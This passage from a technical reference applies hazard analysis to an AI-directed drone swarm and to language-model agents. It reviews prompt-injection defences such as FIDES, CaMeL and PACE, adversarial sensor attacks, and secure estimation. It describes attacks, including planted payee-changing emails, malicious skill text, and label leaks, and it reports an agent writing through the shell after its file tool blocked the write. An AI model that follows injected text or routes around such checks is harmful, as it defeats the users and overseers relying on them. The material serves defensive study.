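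| Command given | The agent orders a drone out of its permitted area | Prevents the hazard | A safe default, such as staying on the route |
| Command not given | The agent receives a detection and raises no alert | Nothing, as there is no command to stop | A second controller that can raise the alert |
| Given too early or out of order | The agent sends a drone off before its neighbour is in place to cover the gap | Prevents the hazard | A way to issue the command again once the condition holds |
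| Given too late | The alert goes out after the intruder has crossed | Nothing | A second controller that acts before the deadline |
| Held too long | The drone hovers over a decoy | Ends the command | A substitute command, such as returning to the route |
| Stopped too soon | The drone leaves an intruder before the guards arrive | Helps only if an explicit command ends the watch | A second controller that can renew the command |

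Suppression therefore deals with commands that are present and wrong. Commands that are absent, late or cut short, such as the missing alert in UCA-05, need insertion. Like a second-level constraint, the second controller needs an information source that the same attack does not affect.

A monitor that inserts commands also gives an attacker something new to trigger. If the flight control system orders a drone home whenever the radio link drops, an intruder with a jammer can clear drones from a stretch of perimeter at will. A monitor that only blocks can be tricked into refusing good commands, which may be bad enough, but it can't be tricked into issuing a harmful one. Inserting monitors can also conflict, since one may order a drone home along a path that another forbids, so the result about running several side by side no longer holds.

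### Constraints on information

Some constraints fail Schneider's first condition because they can't be judged one run at a time. For example, the calendar agent must not reveal a private medical appointment. Suppose it emails colleagues that the meeting has moved to four o'clock. The email mentions nothing private, but if the agent picks four o'clock only when the clash is medical, a colleague who has noticed the pattern can infer the reason. Whether the email leaks depends on what the agent would have written in a different run, where the appointment was a haircut.

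A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the analyst wants. Examples are the state machine that forbids sending after a file read and the conservative policy that blocked the calendar agent's notifications along with the leak.

Labels like those proposed for the calendar agent's tools are more selective, because they block only private data and whatever derives from it. In ordinary code, software can track which values went into each result. Nobody can do that inside a language model, so it is safest to treat everything a model writes after reading a private item as private.

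Prompt injection is the same problem in the other direction, since untrusted text must not influence commands. Again, a single run cannot show whether this holds, because that depends on what the agent would have ordered without the planted sentence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) relates recent defences to Biba's integrity model, an older scheme for protecting data from improper changes. In the version the paper uses, a program that reads low-integrity data drops to that level, and it may not write to anything above its own level. An agent that has read an outside document therefore may not issue a mission command until a trusted channel, such as the operator, approves it. This rule concerns the order of events in one run, so a monitor can enforce it.

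Labels have two known weak points. The first is implicit flow, in which a decision carries information that the content does not. If an agent sends a routine status message only when a secret document mentions a raid, the message's arrival reveals the secret, and software that labels only the text misses the leak. The second is that labels can be assigned wrongly. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most schemes treat the user's own input as trusted, which is wrong if somebody tricks the user into pasting in a hostile document.

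### When a monitor can be relied on

The theory so far assumes that the monitor works. James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force set out three requirements for a reference monitor, the mechanism that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. It must be impossible to bypass, the programs it governs must not be able to alter it, and it must be small and simple enough for someone to verify that it is correct.

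Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 design principles overlap with these. Complete mediation means checking every access, and economy of mechanism means keeping the checker simple. Least privilege gives each program only the access its task requires, and fail-safe defaults mean refusing anything not explicitly allowed.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Anderson's criteria to defences for language-model agents. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never write outside this folder", fails all three. The model may not follow it, so an action can bypass it. It sits in the same input as the untrusted text it should control, and that text can override it. Nobody can verify it, because its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour people cannot inspect.

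A second language model that judges each action before it happens is a stronger candidate for enforcing a constraint. Ordinary code can call the judge every time, so it can meet the first criterion. Li and colleagues tested the judges in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. They replayed five kinds of broken reply in each agent, including an empty reply and a dropped connection, and the action stayed blocked in all ten combinations. The fail-safe default worked as intended, although it took one to three minutes of retries. The Codex judge approved 30 out of 30 harmless actions, and the Claude Code judge approved 14 out of 15.

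The judge still falls short on tampering and verification. Both judges read the text of the proposed action, which the agent wrote. The Codex judge also reads tool output and the agent's own justification, and it stores its verdict in a file that the agent can write. An attacker whose planted text steers the agent can therefore try to steer the judge in the same way. Li and colleagues did not test this attack, so their experiment does not measure how often it succeeds. The objection rests on the design, but it is strong because a judge built from a language model is open to the same manipulation it is meant to detect.

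Code outside the model can fail too, usually by leaving a path uncovered. In Google's Gemini CLI, the file tool blocked writes outside the workspace even in the most permissive mode, but a shell command could still write there. In all five runs with a live model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Schneider had warned in general terms that a rule about sending can fail if its list of ways to send is incomplete, and that some of those ways lie deep inside the system. All three agents could also edit their own settings files in the permissive mode. Li and colleagues showed that the files were writable but did not show that an agent would apply the altered settings. Even so, a monitor that takes its rules from such a file is not tamper-proof.

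### Four statuses

Each constraint in the list can now carry a status. The grading is this reference's own, and no standard defines it.

- Enforced: the constraint holds whatever the network outputs, because a mechanism outside the network decides.
- Proved: somebody has shown mathematically that it holds for a fixed network over a stated set of inputs.
- Measured: somebody has estimated how often it fails under stated attacks.
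- Aspiration: it has no mechanism, proof or measurement behind it.

A constraint counts as enforced only if a finite record of one run would reveal a violation. The mechanism must also be able to stop the event that completes the violation, or issue the missing command in time. It must receive a signal that changes when the rule is broken, and it must meet Anderson's criteria. If any of these conditions fails, the analyst has to rewrite the constraint or accept a lower status for it.

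The status applies to a constraint and its mechanism together, and it can change. Retraining the vision model invalidates a proof about the old weights and makes old measurements doubtful, but an enforced constraint still holds. A distance limit can hold perfectly whether or not the drone sees the intruder. Proofs and attack rates for the network itself address that question, so the list is not a simple ranking of usefulness.

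The table grades six illustrative constraints for the drone system. Each grade applies only if somebody has built the mechanism or done the work described.

| Constraint | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No drone goes more than 225 metres from its route | Enforced | The flight control system refuses the command. This assumes a true position reading |
| After the agent reads text from outside the base, no mission command takes effect until the operator confirms it | Enforced | The tool server records what the agent has read and holds the command. This assumes that no other path leads to the drones |
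| On 1,000 stored images of people, no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel makes the vision model lose the person | Proved | A verification program has checked these images on this network. The proof does not cover a printed patch |
| An alert from the tool server reaches the operator within five seconds | Measured | Engineers have timed it with and without jamming. No monitor can stop the sixth second |
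| The agent ignores instructions in the documents it reads | Aspiration; measured after testing | The only mechanism is a line in the prompt |
| The vision model is not deceived by patches | Aspiration | No part of the system can observe a deception |

A small rewrite can raise a constraint's status, as with the alert deadline. The tool server can send the operator's console a short signal every second, and the console can sound its own alarm when five seconds pass without one. Jamming the radio link blocks the signal and triggers the alarm, which doesn't depend on the link. The console still can't guarantee that a particular alert arrives, but it can guarantee that the operator does not mistake a dead link for a period with no alerts.

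The patch constraint can't be handled this way because it contains the word "deceived". To detect a deception, a monitor would have to compare the model's output ("no person") with the truth, but it has only the image and the output. If a program could reliably tell from the image that a person was there, the designers would use it in place of the vision model. The analyst can substitute a rule about something observable, such as the previous section's requirement that a moving thermal return without a matching detection cause an alert. Software can apply that rule every time. An intruder who hides from both sensors still gets through, and the record should list that case under the original constraint, which remains an aspiration.

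### Checking a published set of constraints against its code

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test of the grading because it is one of the few published analyses that go from hazards to constraints to working code. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool in which language models draft STPA analyses, then applied STPA to tools of that kind. The slides *Is my STPA tool safe?* (2025) had already applied STPA to an STPA tool, to write requirements for the aviation industry's tool-qualification process. The 2026 paper covers tools that use language models, with hazards such as an unlogged model call or a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

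The result is 21 principles on the analysis the tool writes and 8 on the machinery around the model. To check that the 8 follow from the tool's design, the team had models analyse the tool and searched the output with keyword patterns. Two frontier models touched on all 8, and a weaker pair touched on 3. In one comparison, the weaker pair touched on 6 with no principles in the prompt and 3 with the full set. Keyword matches depend on how much a model writes, as the team acknowledges, so they support the derivation only weakly, and they don't test whether the principles can be enforced.

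For enforcement, the paper maps each of the 8 to a point in the code, and an automated test confirms that the code exists. What that code does varies a good deal:

| Principle | What the code does | Effect on the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Log every call; record the settings of each run; record the model version; record which principles were in force | Writes entries to a log or a run record | None, but a reviewer can detect a change afterwards |
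| Keep little data | Stores fingerprints of prompts and replies instead of the text, unless the engineer asks for the text | None |
| Compare models by meaning | Matches similar findings from different models | None, but the engineer sees where models disagree |
| Validate before export | Blocks the PDF and the email while errors remain | Limits which output leaves the tool |
| Resist prompt injection | The map lists "prompt-injection resistance" | Asks the model to comply |

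The constraints in the first three rows apply to the software around the model. They are worth having and hold regardless of what the model writes, but in the terms used by Basin and colleagues, they observe and do not control.

The export check is a true monitor. It counts validation errors and releases the report only if there are none or the engineer enters a written reason for an override. Anyone can still bypass it, because the tool always writes the same analysis as plain files for the engineer to repair, and those files can be emailed from another program. The validators also check only the form of a constraint. They reject one that contains a word like "adequate" but would pass a wrong one that contains a precise number.

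The most strongly enforced constraint is one of the 21 principles for the analysis. For every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, the software creates a slot that the model must fill with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. Catching a missing command requires a second controller, and the software plays that role here, so the model cannot skip a type. The model can still give a bad answer. When one model returned eight unreadable answers, the software recorded them as "not applicable". A fail-safe default would have left those slots open as unresolved hazards, though the log does show the substitution.

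The software also starts every model call with no history, which enforces the rule that nothing carries over between sessions. Including these cases, the paper describes code that enforces about half of the 21, mostly validators that run after the model has finished. Others, such as "consider hazards arising from interactions between components", rely only on the prompt.

Tetteh and colleagues tested the prompt with 20 requests designed to provoke errors such as invented citations, and scored the replies from 0 to 2. With the 21 principles in the prompt, the mean score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 and the share of fully safe replies from 10% to 80%. A general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest made no significant difference. The effect of the 21 principles is large, and under the grading above they count as measured when used as prompt text. However, the requests were fixed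 in advance, the team wrote its own scoring rules, and a fifth of the replies were still not fully safe.

Adding the eight machinery principles to the prompt did not improve the score. Tetteh and colleagues explain that single requests do not exercise logging or export. The lack of improvement hardly matters for seven of the principles, because their code runs whether or not the prompt mentions them. The eighth, resistance to prompt injection, calls for checks on the origin and integrity of inputs, but the map includes no such check.

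## Checking where inputs come from

In many loss scenarios, a controller acts on input from an attacker. In the drone system, an intruder with a radio could forge a mission command or replay an old position report. Someone without a radio could hide a sentence in a document that the agent reads. All three can cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone leaves its stretch of the perimeter without the operator intending it. Tracing each path back gives the same constraint, that only inputs of known origin may influence a given action.

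The analyst has to write out the acceptable input sources for each action, because a source that is good enough for one action may be too weak for another. The assignments below are illustrative.

| Action | Inputs that may influence it |
|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Any sensor or detection, since a missed intruder costs more than a false alert |
| Stay silent about a detected person | A valid friendly tag |
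| Send a drone off its route | The operator's intent, authenticated position reports, detections in a fixed format |
| Send information outside the base | The operator's intent |

### Authenticated and fresh messages

For ordinary data links, engineers have long had a good answer in message authentication. The sender and receiver share a secret key *k*. The sender computes a short code and attaches it to the message:

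*code = F(k, sender, counter, time, reading)*

Nobody can predict the output of *F* without the key. The receiver repeats the calculation and makes three checks:

- The code matches, so someone with the key wrote the message and nobody has altered it since.
- The counter is higher than the last one accepted, so the message is not a replay.
- The time falls within a set window. An attacker can record a message while jamming it and deliver it later. Its counter is still new, so only the time gives it away.

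The encrypted radio link proposed in the previous sections does not by itself stop replay, because an attacker can resend a message without being able to read it. Suppose someone records a drone's position report as it passes a stretch of perimeter and replays it a minute later. The coverage monitor then counts the stretch as just seen, so it can go unwatched for 150 seconds instead of the 90-second limit. Similarly, the console sounds an alarm when the tool server's regular signal stops, but an attacker who jams the alerts could replay old signals to keep the alarm from sounding.

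One of the blue team's hazards is that an adversary captures a drone, along with the key stored on it. If the whole swarm shares one key, the attacker can then imitate every drone. Each drone therefore needs its own key, which the tool server can cancel. With digital signatures, the sender signs with a private key and the receiver checks with a public one, so capturing a receiver doesn't let anyone forge the sender's messages.

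Authentication protects a message only after the sender applies the key. If an attacker fakes the satellite signal, the drone computes a false position and sends it with a valid code. Likewise, a camera image can be authentic even though the intruder in it is wearing a friendly uniform or an adversarial patch that keeps the vision model from detecting anyone. None of the three attacks on UCA-05 (disguise, patch and decoy) involves a forged message, so authenticating every link in the system would not stop them.

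### What a friendly tag establishes

The blue team uses AprilTags to try to authenticate something in the scene itself, but anyone who can photograph a printed tag can copy it. Changing the tags daily only limits how long a copy is useful, because a tag photographed in the morning still works that afternoon.

The tool server can detect some copied tags with simple checks. It can reject a tag number that appears in two places at once, or one that belongs to a soldier who is not on duty. These checks fail if the intruder copies the tag of a soldier who is on duty but out of view.

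In a better design, the drone broadcasts a random number, and the soldier's device returns a code computed from that number and a secret key. An old reply is useless because the drone sends a new number each time. An intruder can still steal a device, or relay the drone's number to a real soldier elsewhere and pass back the reply. A short time limit on replies makes relaying harder. The reply also shows only that a device is nearby, so an intruder walking beside a soldier might pass unless the server compares the number of replies with the number of people in view.

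### How labels work in an agent

Language-model agents need a different mechanism, because dangerous input often arrives over an authentic channel. A mail server can verify which domain sent an email, but not whether the agent should follow instructions inside it. Since nobody can make a model reliably separate instructions from data, software around the model has to track the source of each piece of text.

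*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind from Microsoft. Every piece of data has an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. For example, trusted text joined to untrusted text is untrusted, and if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

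The labels then pass through the agent as follows.

1. The user's request and the developer's instructions start as trusted and public. A wrapper around each tool labels the data that the tool returns, field by field if necessary.
2. Everything the model writes takes the combined label of everything in its context.
3. If a tool result would lower the context's integrity, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner stays trusted and can still pass the variable to another tool.
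4. If the task depends on what the text says, the planner can put a question to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable with an untrusted label.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy for that tool and either runs the call or refuses it.

An attacker who controls the text in step 4 can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, but cannot make it call a tool.

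*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which uses the same division between two models. CaMeL differs from FIDES mainly in how it plans. FIDES plans one step at a time and lets the planner see trusted results as they arrive. In CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers.

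### An email that changes the payee

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a caterer's December invoice, which is in the inbox. An attacker has sent an email in the caterer's name saying that its account number has changed. The table shows how FIDES handles this case under a policy that requires both the payment call and the recipient to be trusted.

| Step | Event | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user types the request | Trusted |
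| 2 | The email tool returns the attacker's message | Untrusted |
| 3 | FIDES hides the message in a variable | The planner's context stays trusted |
| 4 | The quarantined model extracts the account number and the amount | Both untrusted |
| 5 | The planner proposes a payment using both variables | Call trusted; recipient and amount untrusted |
| 6 | The policy engine compares the labels with the policy | Refused because of the recipient |

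The policy blocks the payment at step 6, before any money moves. It does not detect that the email is fraudulent, so it would also block a genuine change of account. The agent can then propose the payment again, using the account number from the bank's trusted list of saved payees. The amount still comes from the email, so the policy also needs to cap it or require the user to confirm payments above some figure.

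The result depends on the rule. Costa and colleagues describe a rule of this form for sending messages, which requires the recipient to be trusted but not the text. For the payment tool in their experiments, they used a looser rule that checks the label of the call and ignores the labels of its arguments. Under that rule, step 6 would approve the payment to the attacker, because the planner chose to pay without reading the email. An engineer who adopts the system should check which rule applies to each tool.

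Some requests can't be carried out safely. If the user says "pay whatever the file tells you to", the only recipient available is an untrusted one, so the policy must either refuse a legitimate task or let the file choose where the money goes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) attributes one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's own evaluation to this case, and reports that CaMeL's designers treat it as outside their threat model. The same kind of attack succeeded twice in 1,296 attacked runs against the paper's own agent, Randori. A person who knows the caterer's real account number could catch this attack, which a label can't detect.

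### Authority for each field

Two systems from 2026 make the check at the tool call more detailed. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives every field of a call its own rule. Text from an error log may fill in the path of the file to repair, once trusted code has checked that the path is valid, but it can't fill in the field that records a manager's approval. The system tracks influence as well as copying. If an agent picks a tool from a trusted list because an email told it to, the choice counts as untrusted even though the tool's name came from the list.

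The call must also be authorised separately from its contents. In the payment case, this would stop an email from causing a correct payment to be sent twice. Santos-Grueiro's tests of the design included 400 coding episodes, in which agents safely completed 231 tasks and no unauthorised field, effect or call got through. The guarantee relies on the code that validates each value and on a complete record of influences, both of which are in the trusted part of the system.

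*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also covers attackers who write the descriptions of tools and the reusable instructions, called skills, that agents load. In its example, a skill's code sends an email with whatever body the model supplies. One version of the accompanying text instructs the model to use a fixed template, and another instructs it to copy a password into the body. The code is identical, so reviewing it before installation can't distinguish the two versions. PACE therefore decides just before each call whether to allow it. It builds a graph of what influenced the call and checks the call's effects against permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request.

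On eight benchmarks, the system had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied in 14, and it lowered task completion by at most three points. However, the proofs cover a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version can restore calls that the influence check had blocked and can run repaired calls without checking them again. The matching that detects protected data in a call also misses paraphrases and translations. A small search for attacks tailored to the defence failed on all 30 targets, but with so few targets the true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

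### What the checks cost

Most of the evidence on how these checks affect task completion comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with malicious instructions planted in the data. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Costa and colleagues report were completed with OpenAI's o1 model when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | No defence | Policy checks on an ordinary agent | FIDES with policy checks |
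|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack messages | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |
| Mean of the four | 84 | 44 | 61 |

The middle column shows results when the agent does not hide untrusted text in variables. Once the agent reads one untrusted message, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks most later actions. Hiding the text in variables recovers much of this loss. The remaining loss, which the designers call modest, is still 23 points compared with the undefended agent, and 34 points with the older GPT-4o.

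In the attack tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. None succeeded against FIDES with its checks on, after the team set aside three that it judged harmless or wrongly scored. The team had labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This is a clean way to test the enforcement, but people deploying an agent won't have the list of attacks in advance.

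Narisetty and colleagues quote a completion rate of 77% for CaMeL, against 84% for an undefended agent, with 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens. Costa and colleagues did not measure the overhead of FIDES. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for CaMeL and 29.6 times for FIDES when both are adapted to agents that operate a computer screen. FIDES sends its planner the full history at every step, whereas CaMeL plans once.

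Later tests of CaMeL have been less favorable. Garby and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its policy checks off, it completed 67% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. Turning the checks on lowered both figures to 37.5%, and CaMeL then blocked every attack in the runs that finished. The sample is small, and the researchers were comparing CaMeL with a system of their own. But they also cite TypeGuard, a separate system that went from completing 15 of 21 Slack tasks to 8 when its designers turned on similar policies.

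Their Randori agent completed 65% to 75% of the same banking tasks with its checks always on. Part of the gain comes from letting the planner approve some untrusted values before it has seen any outside data. Both successful attacks exploited these approvals, and disallowing them lowered completion by about 10 percentage points on each of the two models they retested. They also found that 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack needed no label, because the planner had committed to its tool calls before the attacker's text could reach it.

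Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 longer tasks for *AgentDyn* in which the agent must change its plan along the way and follow some helpful instructions from outside, such as a notice to log in before checkout. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need replanning. CaMeL completed none of the new tasks with any of the four main models, while undefended GPT-4o completed 53%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but attackers had little to hijack because it completed no tasks. The researchers did not test FIDES.

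The zero may overstate the problem. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each setting. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds that CaMeL must know the format of each tool's output in advance, since it writes the program before seeing any results. A test without these policies and formats would understate what CaMeL can do. Still, Li, Wen and colleagues' explanation is convincing, because a plan fixed in advance can't include a step the agent discovers only halfway through.

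AgentDojo is also becoming less useful as a security test. *APPA* (2026) omits it because current frontier models resist its planted instructions without any defence. Zero successful attacks on such a model therefore doesn't show whether a label system works.

### How labels fail

Every label system depends on someone deciding what to trust. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* notes that writing labels by hand takes a lot of work and that inferring them is unreliable. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Defaulting to "untrusted" is safer, because a forgotten label then leads to a refused task that someone will complain about.

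A partial remedy for hostile text that users paste into a trusted request is to label pasted text as untrusted. The software that receives the request could do this because it can usually tell pasting from typing. Users who want the agent to follow the pasted text would then have to confirm it. Tool descriptions raise a similar problem, because Costa and colleagues assume that they are trustworthy. If an attacker wrote a description, the attacker's text would be in the planner's context from the start, labeled as trusted.

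Implicit flows, in which a program's decisions give away a secret, are another weak point. Garby and colleagues found one in CaMeL. A program first sets two variables, "rich" and "poor", to true. If the account balance is above a threshold, the program sets "poor" to false, and CaMeL marks "poor" as secret. The program then sets "rich" to false if "poor" is true. When the balance is high, this step does not run, so "rich" stays true and is not marked secret. The program may then send an email if "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is above the threshold.

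A second leak is in CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Each retry can reveal whether the policy blocked the last attempt, and repeated retries can reveal a whole secret one bit at a time.

FIDES has a similar gap by design. It restricts direct copying of secrets, but someone watching the sequence of tool calls may still infer a little about them. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this would forbid almost any public action after the agent has read something private. FIDES can also let yes-or-no answers from untrusted text influence actions, on the grounds that one bit is too little to carry an instruction. This is reasonable for one answer, but 16 answers can select among 65,536 options, so the policy should limit the number of answers per task. The team did not test this feature.

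The drone system shows the opposite failure, in which the labels are right but too strict. An intruder controls part of what the cameras see, so every detection is untrusted in the sense used here. If untrusted data could never influence a mission, the swarm could not respond to anyone. The designers can instead restrict what a detection contains. If the vision model can send only a category from a fixed list, a position and a confidence score, a sentence painted on a wall never reaches the agent as text. The intruder can still use a decoy to influence which category the model reports.

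### Grading the constraints

The grades again assume that the mechanisms exist. No row is graded "proved", because none is a result about a fixed network. Garby and colleagues' machine-checked theorem is about the software around the model, so it strengthens the case for enforcement.

| Constraint | Status | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The flight control system accepts only authentic, fresh mission commands | Enforced | Secret keys, with a separate key for each drone |
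| An authenticated position report is true | Aspiration | Nothing in the message tests the satellite signal |
| The system stays silent only about people with a valid tag | Enforced for people it detects | The tool server's check; it does nothing for a person the vision model misses |
| Only friendly troops carry valid printed tags | Aspiration | Intruders not copying them |
| No payment goes to an account number with an untrusted label | Enforced | A rule that checks arguments, and no other way to pay |
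| Every input carries the right label | Aspiration | People and defaults |
| Secrets do not leak through CaMeL's or FIDES's control decisions | Aspiration | Known gaps in both |
| PACE, as tested, stops calls outside the user's authority | Measured | Eight benchmarks and a small adaptive search |

Engineers can raise the grade for correct labels to "measured" by planting a harmless marked account number in every source the agent reads, including pasted text and tool descriptions, and asking the agent to pay it. Each payment that goes through means that a source has a wrong or missing label, or that a tool's rule ignores its arguments.

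## Sensing paths that do not depend on a learned model

Keys and labels can't detect a reading that was already false when they were applied, so the drone system can pass every check in the previous section and still have the wrong process model.

*Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern for a fictional nuclear reactor run by software instead of human operators. Machine-learning classifiers read the plant's instruments, and other algorithms choose a strategy and carry it out. An attacker who falsifies the data before it reaches the classifiers could make the software choose a strategy that causes a safety event. In another scenario, distorted data about the control rods makes the reactor shut down unnecessarily. In both cases, the classifiers and the strategy software work as built.

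These scenarios need only one manipulated input. The constraint that breaks them has two halves:

- For each quantity whose misjudgement leads to a hazard, the system must also measure that quantity by a path that an input crafted against the network cannot change.
- Something outside the network must compare the two results.

Designers can easily overlook the second half. If they add the thermal sensor proposed earlier against adversarial patches but feed its image to the vision model as an extra channel, the trained weights determine how much the thermal image affects the output. An attacker can then look for a pattern that reduces its influence. The thermal reading has to bypass the vision model and go straight to the tool server.

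### When two sensors count as one

The cheapest way to add redundancy is to run a second neural network on the same camera's images. This helps against random errors, but both networks receive any pattern an attacker puts in the image, and patterns optimised against one network often work on others.

Most self-driving systems use sensor fusion, in which one network combines data from two sensors, usually a camera and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the case for fusion assumes nobody attacks all the sensors at once, and shows that a single object can fool both. An object's shape affects both the laser returns and the camera image, so Cao, Wang and colleagues optimised the shapes of ordinary-looking objects, such as a traffic cone, until the fused system missed them. The attack succeeded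 over 90% of the time across object types and fusion algorithms. It also made an industry-grade driving system crash in every run, but only in simulation. The physical test used 3D-printed objects, with the cone at about one-seventh scale.

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes two later studies that extend this in different directions. A 2024 study used one object to attack camera, LiDAR and radar together. In a 2022 attack, Hallyburton and colleagues used only false LiDAR signals, without access to the models' internals, and defeated all eight perception algorithms tested, some of which also used a camera. The 2022 result is more damaging for fusion because the attack succeeded even though the camera still gave a true image.

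An attacker can also spoof two sensors so that they agree. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) combined a fake camera detection with a matching cluster of LiDAR points. A current perception model accepted the phantom object in 85.5% of attacks over 400 recorded street scenes. Khan inserted the false data into the recordings and built no projector or laser, so the figure is weak evidence of how hard the attack would be on a road.

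*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) attacks the camera or the radar but never both, which isolates how each kind of false input spreads through the fused model. A good score under that threat model shows that the system tolerates one bad sensor, but it doesn't show that the two sensors are independent.

To check independence, the analyst can trace both sensing paths back from the point of comparison to the physical world and list everything they share: the object, the signal, the power supply, the data link, the software, the training images. Three satellite receivers on one drone share the signal, so one transmitter on the ground can fool all three. A camera and a radar observing the same intruder share the object, but ink on the intruder's jacket changes only the camera image.

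A radar cross-check probably makes attacks harder today. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving perception, finds that most attacks on cameras need no inside knowledge, while most attacks on LiDAR and radar assume access to the model. The 2022 LiDAR attack is an exception. The review also finds that defences have developed one sensor at a time, and calls for fusion algorithms that detect inconsistencies between sensors.

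### Voting

Suppose three independent altimeters on a drone read 4.9, 5.1 and 12.0 metres. The mean is 7.3 metres, which matches none of them. The median is 5.1 metres, and it stays between 4.9 and 5.1 whatever value an attacker chooses for the third reading.

If at most *f* of 2*f* + 1 readings are false, the median lies between the lowest and highest true readings. At least *f* + 1 readings are at or above the median, so at least one of them is true. The same holds for the readings at or below the median.

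A median vote of three altimeters fails if two give the same false reading. With readings of 4.9, 12.0 and 12.0, where 4.9 is correct, the median is 12.0 and the drone descends into the ground. Tolerating two false readings takes five altimeters. With only two altimeters, the software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which reading is wrong.

If flying too low is the only hazard, the flight control system can act on the lowest reading instead of the median. One accurate altimeter is then enough to keep the drone up, however many others the attacker controls. However, any false low reading makes the drone climb. The choice of rule depends on which error is worse according to the hazard analysis.

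### Combining sensors through a model of motion

Sensors that measure different things can also check each other, because speed over time gives distance. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how far this can go for linear systems:

*x(t+1) = A x(t)*

*y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)*

Here *x* is the true state (such as position and speed), *y* is the list of sensor readings, and *e* is what the attacker adds to them. Each entry in *e* is always zero if the attacker doesn't control that sensor, and can be any number at any time if they do.

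They proved that software can recover the state despite *f* attacked sensors exactly when the state can still be reconstructed after removing any 2*f* sensors. Suppose that two different states produce different readings on only 2*f* sensors. An attacker who controls half of those sensors can make their readings match the wrong state. The same readings would appear if that state were true and the other half were under attack, so no algorithm can tell which state is true. The median rule is the special case in which every sensor measures the same quantity at one moment.

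A system can therefore never correct attacks on half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues also show that almost all linear systems reach the maximum, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero if the entries of *A* and *C* are drawn at random. This gives little assurance about real systems, because their sensors often measure only one part of the state, which puts exact zeros into *C*.

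For example, a drone flying at constant speed along its route might have a satellite receiver, a radio link that measures its distance from masts on the base, and a speed sensor. The speed reading is the same at two positions 200 metres apart, so only the other two sensors can distinguish them. Without those two, the system can't find the drone's position. It therefore can't correct even one false position reading, although it has three sensors and can detect that something is wrong. Replacing the speed sensor with a third independent position sensor fixes this, since position readings over time also give the speed.

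The theorem has conditions that an analyst must check before relying on it:

- The model of motion is linear and known, and so are the commands sent to the vehicle. This is a fair approximation for a drone in steady flight. It doesn't describe how an image of a person becomes a detection.
- The readings contain no error except the attack. With ordinary noise, a small lie can hide inside it. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) takes up the noisy case.
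- The attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues argue that taking over a sensor is slow compared with the estimation. That suits a hacked sensor, but not a jammer that someone can swing from one antenna to another.

The exact method searches for the smallest set of attacked sensors that explains the readings. This search is trivial for a drone with five sensors but intractable in general for large systems. Fawzi and colleagues offer a fast approximation, but it may correct fewer attacks.

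### Checking a reading against physics

Even without another sensor, physics limits which readings can be correct. A drone with a top speed of 15 metres per second cannot move 225 metres in one second, so the tool server can reject a position report that implies it did. But if a faked satellite signal shifts the reported position sideways at 2 metres per second, every report is plausible, and after 100 seconds the reported position is wrong by 200 metres.

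Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, measured both the benefit of such checks and this weakness. Their setting is factory and engine maintenance. A neural network estimates how many more cycles a machine can run, and a language-model agent reads the estimate and the relevant manual, then issues a work order. An attacker can alter the sensor data or plant text in the manual. ConfGuard puts ordinary code before and after the agent:

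1. The code takes the last 30 estimates it accepted for this machine and brings each up to date. An estimate of 80 cycles made ten cycles ago implies 70 now. The median of these is the reference.
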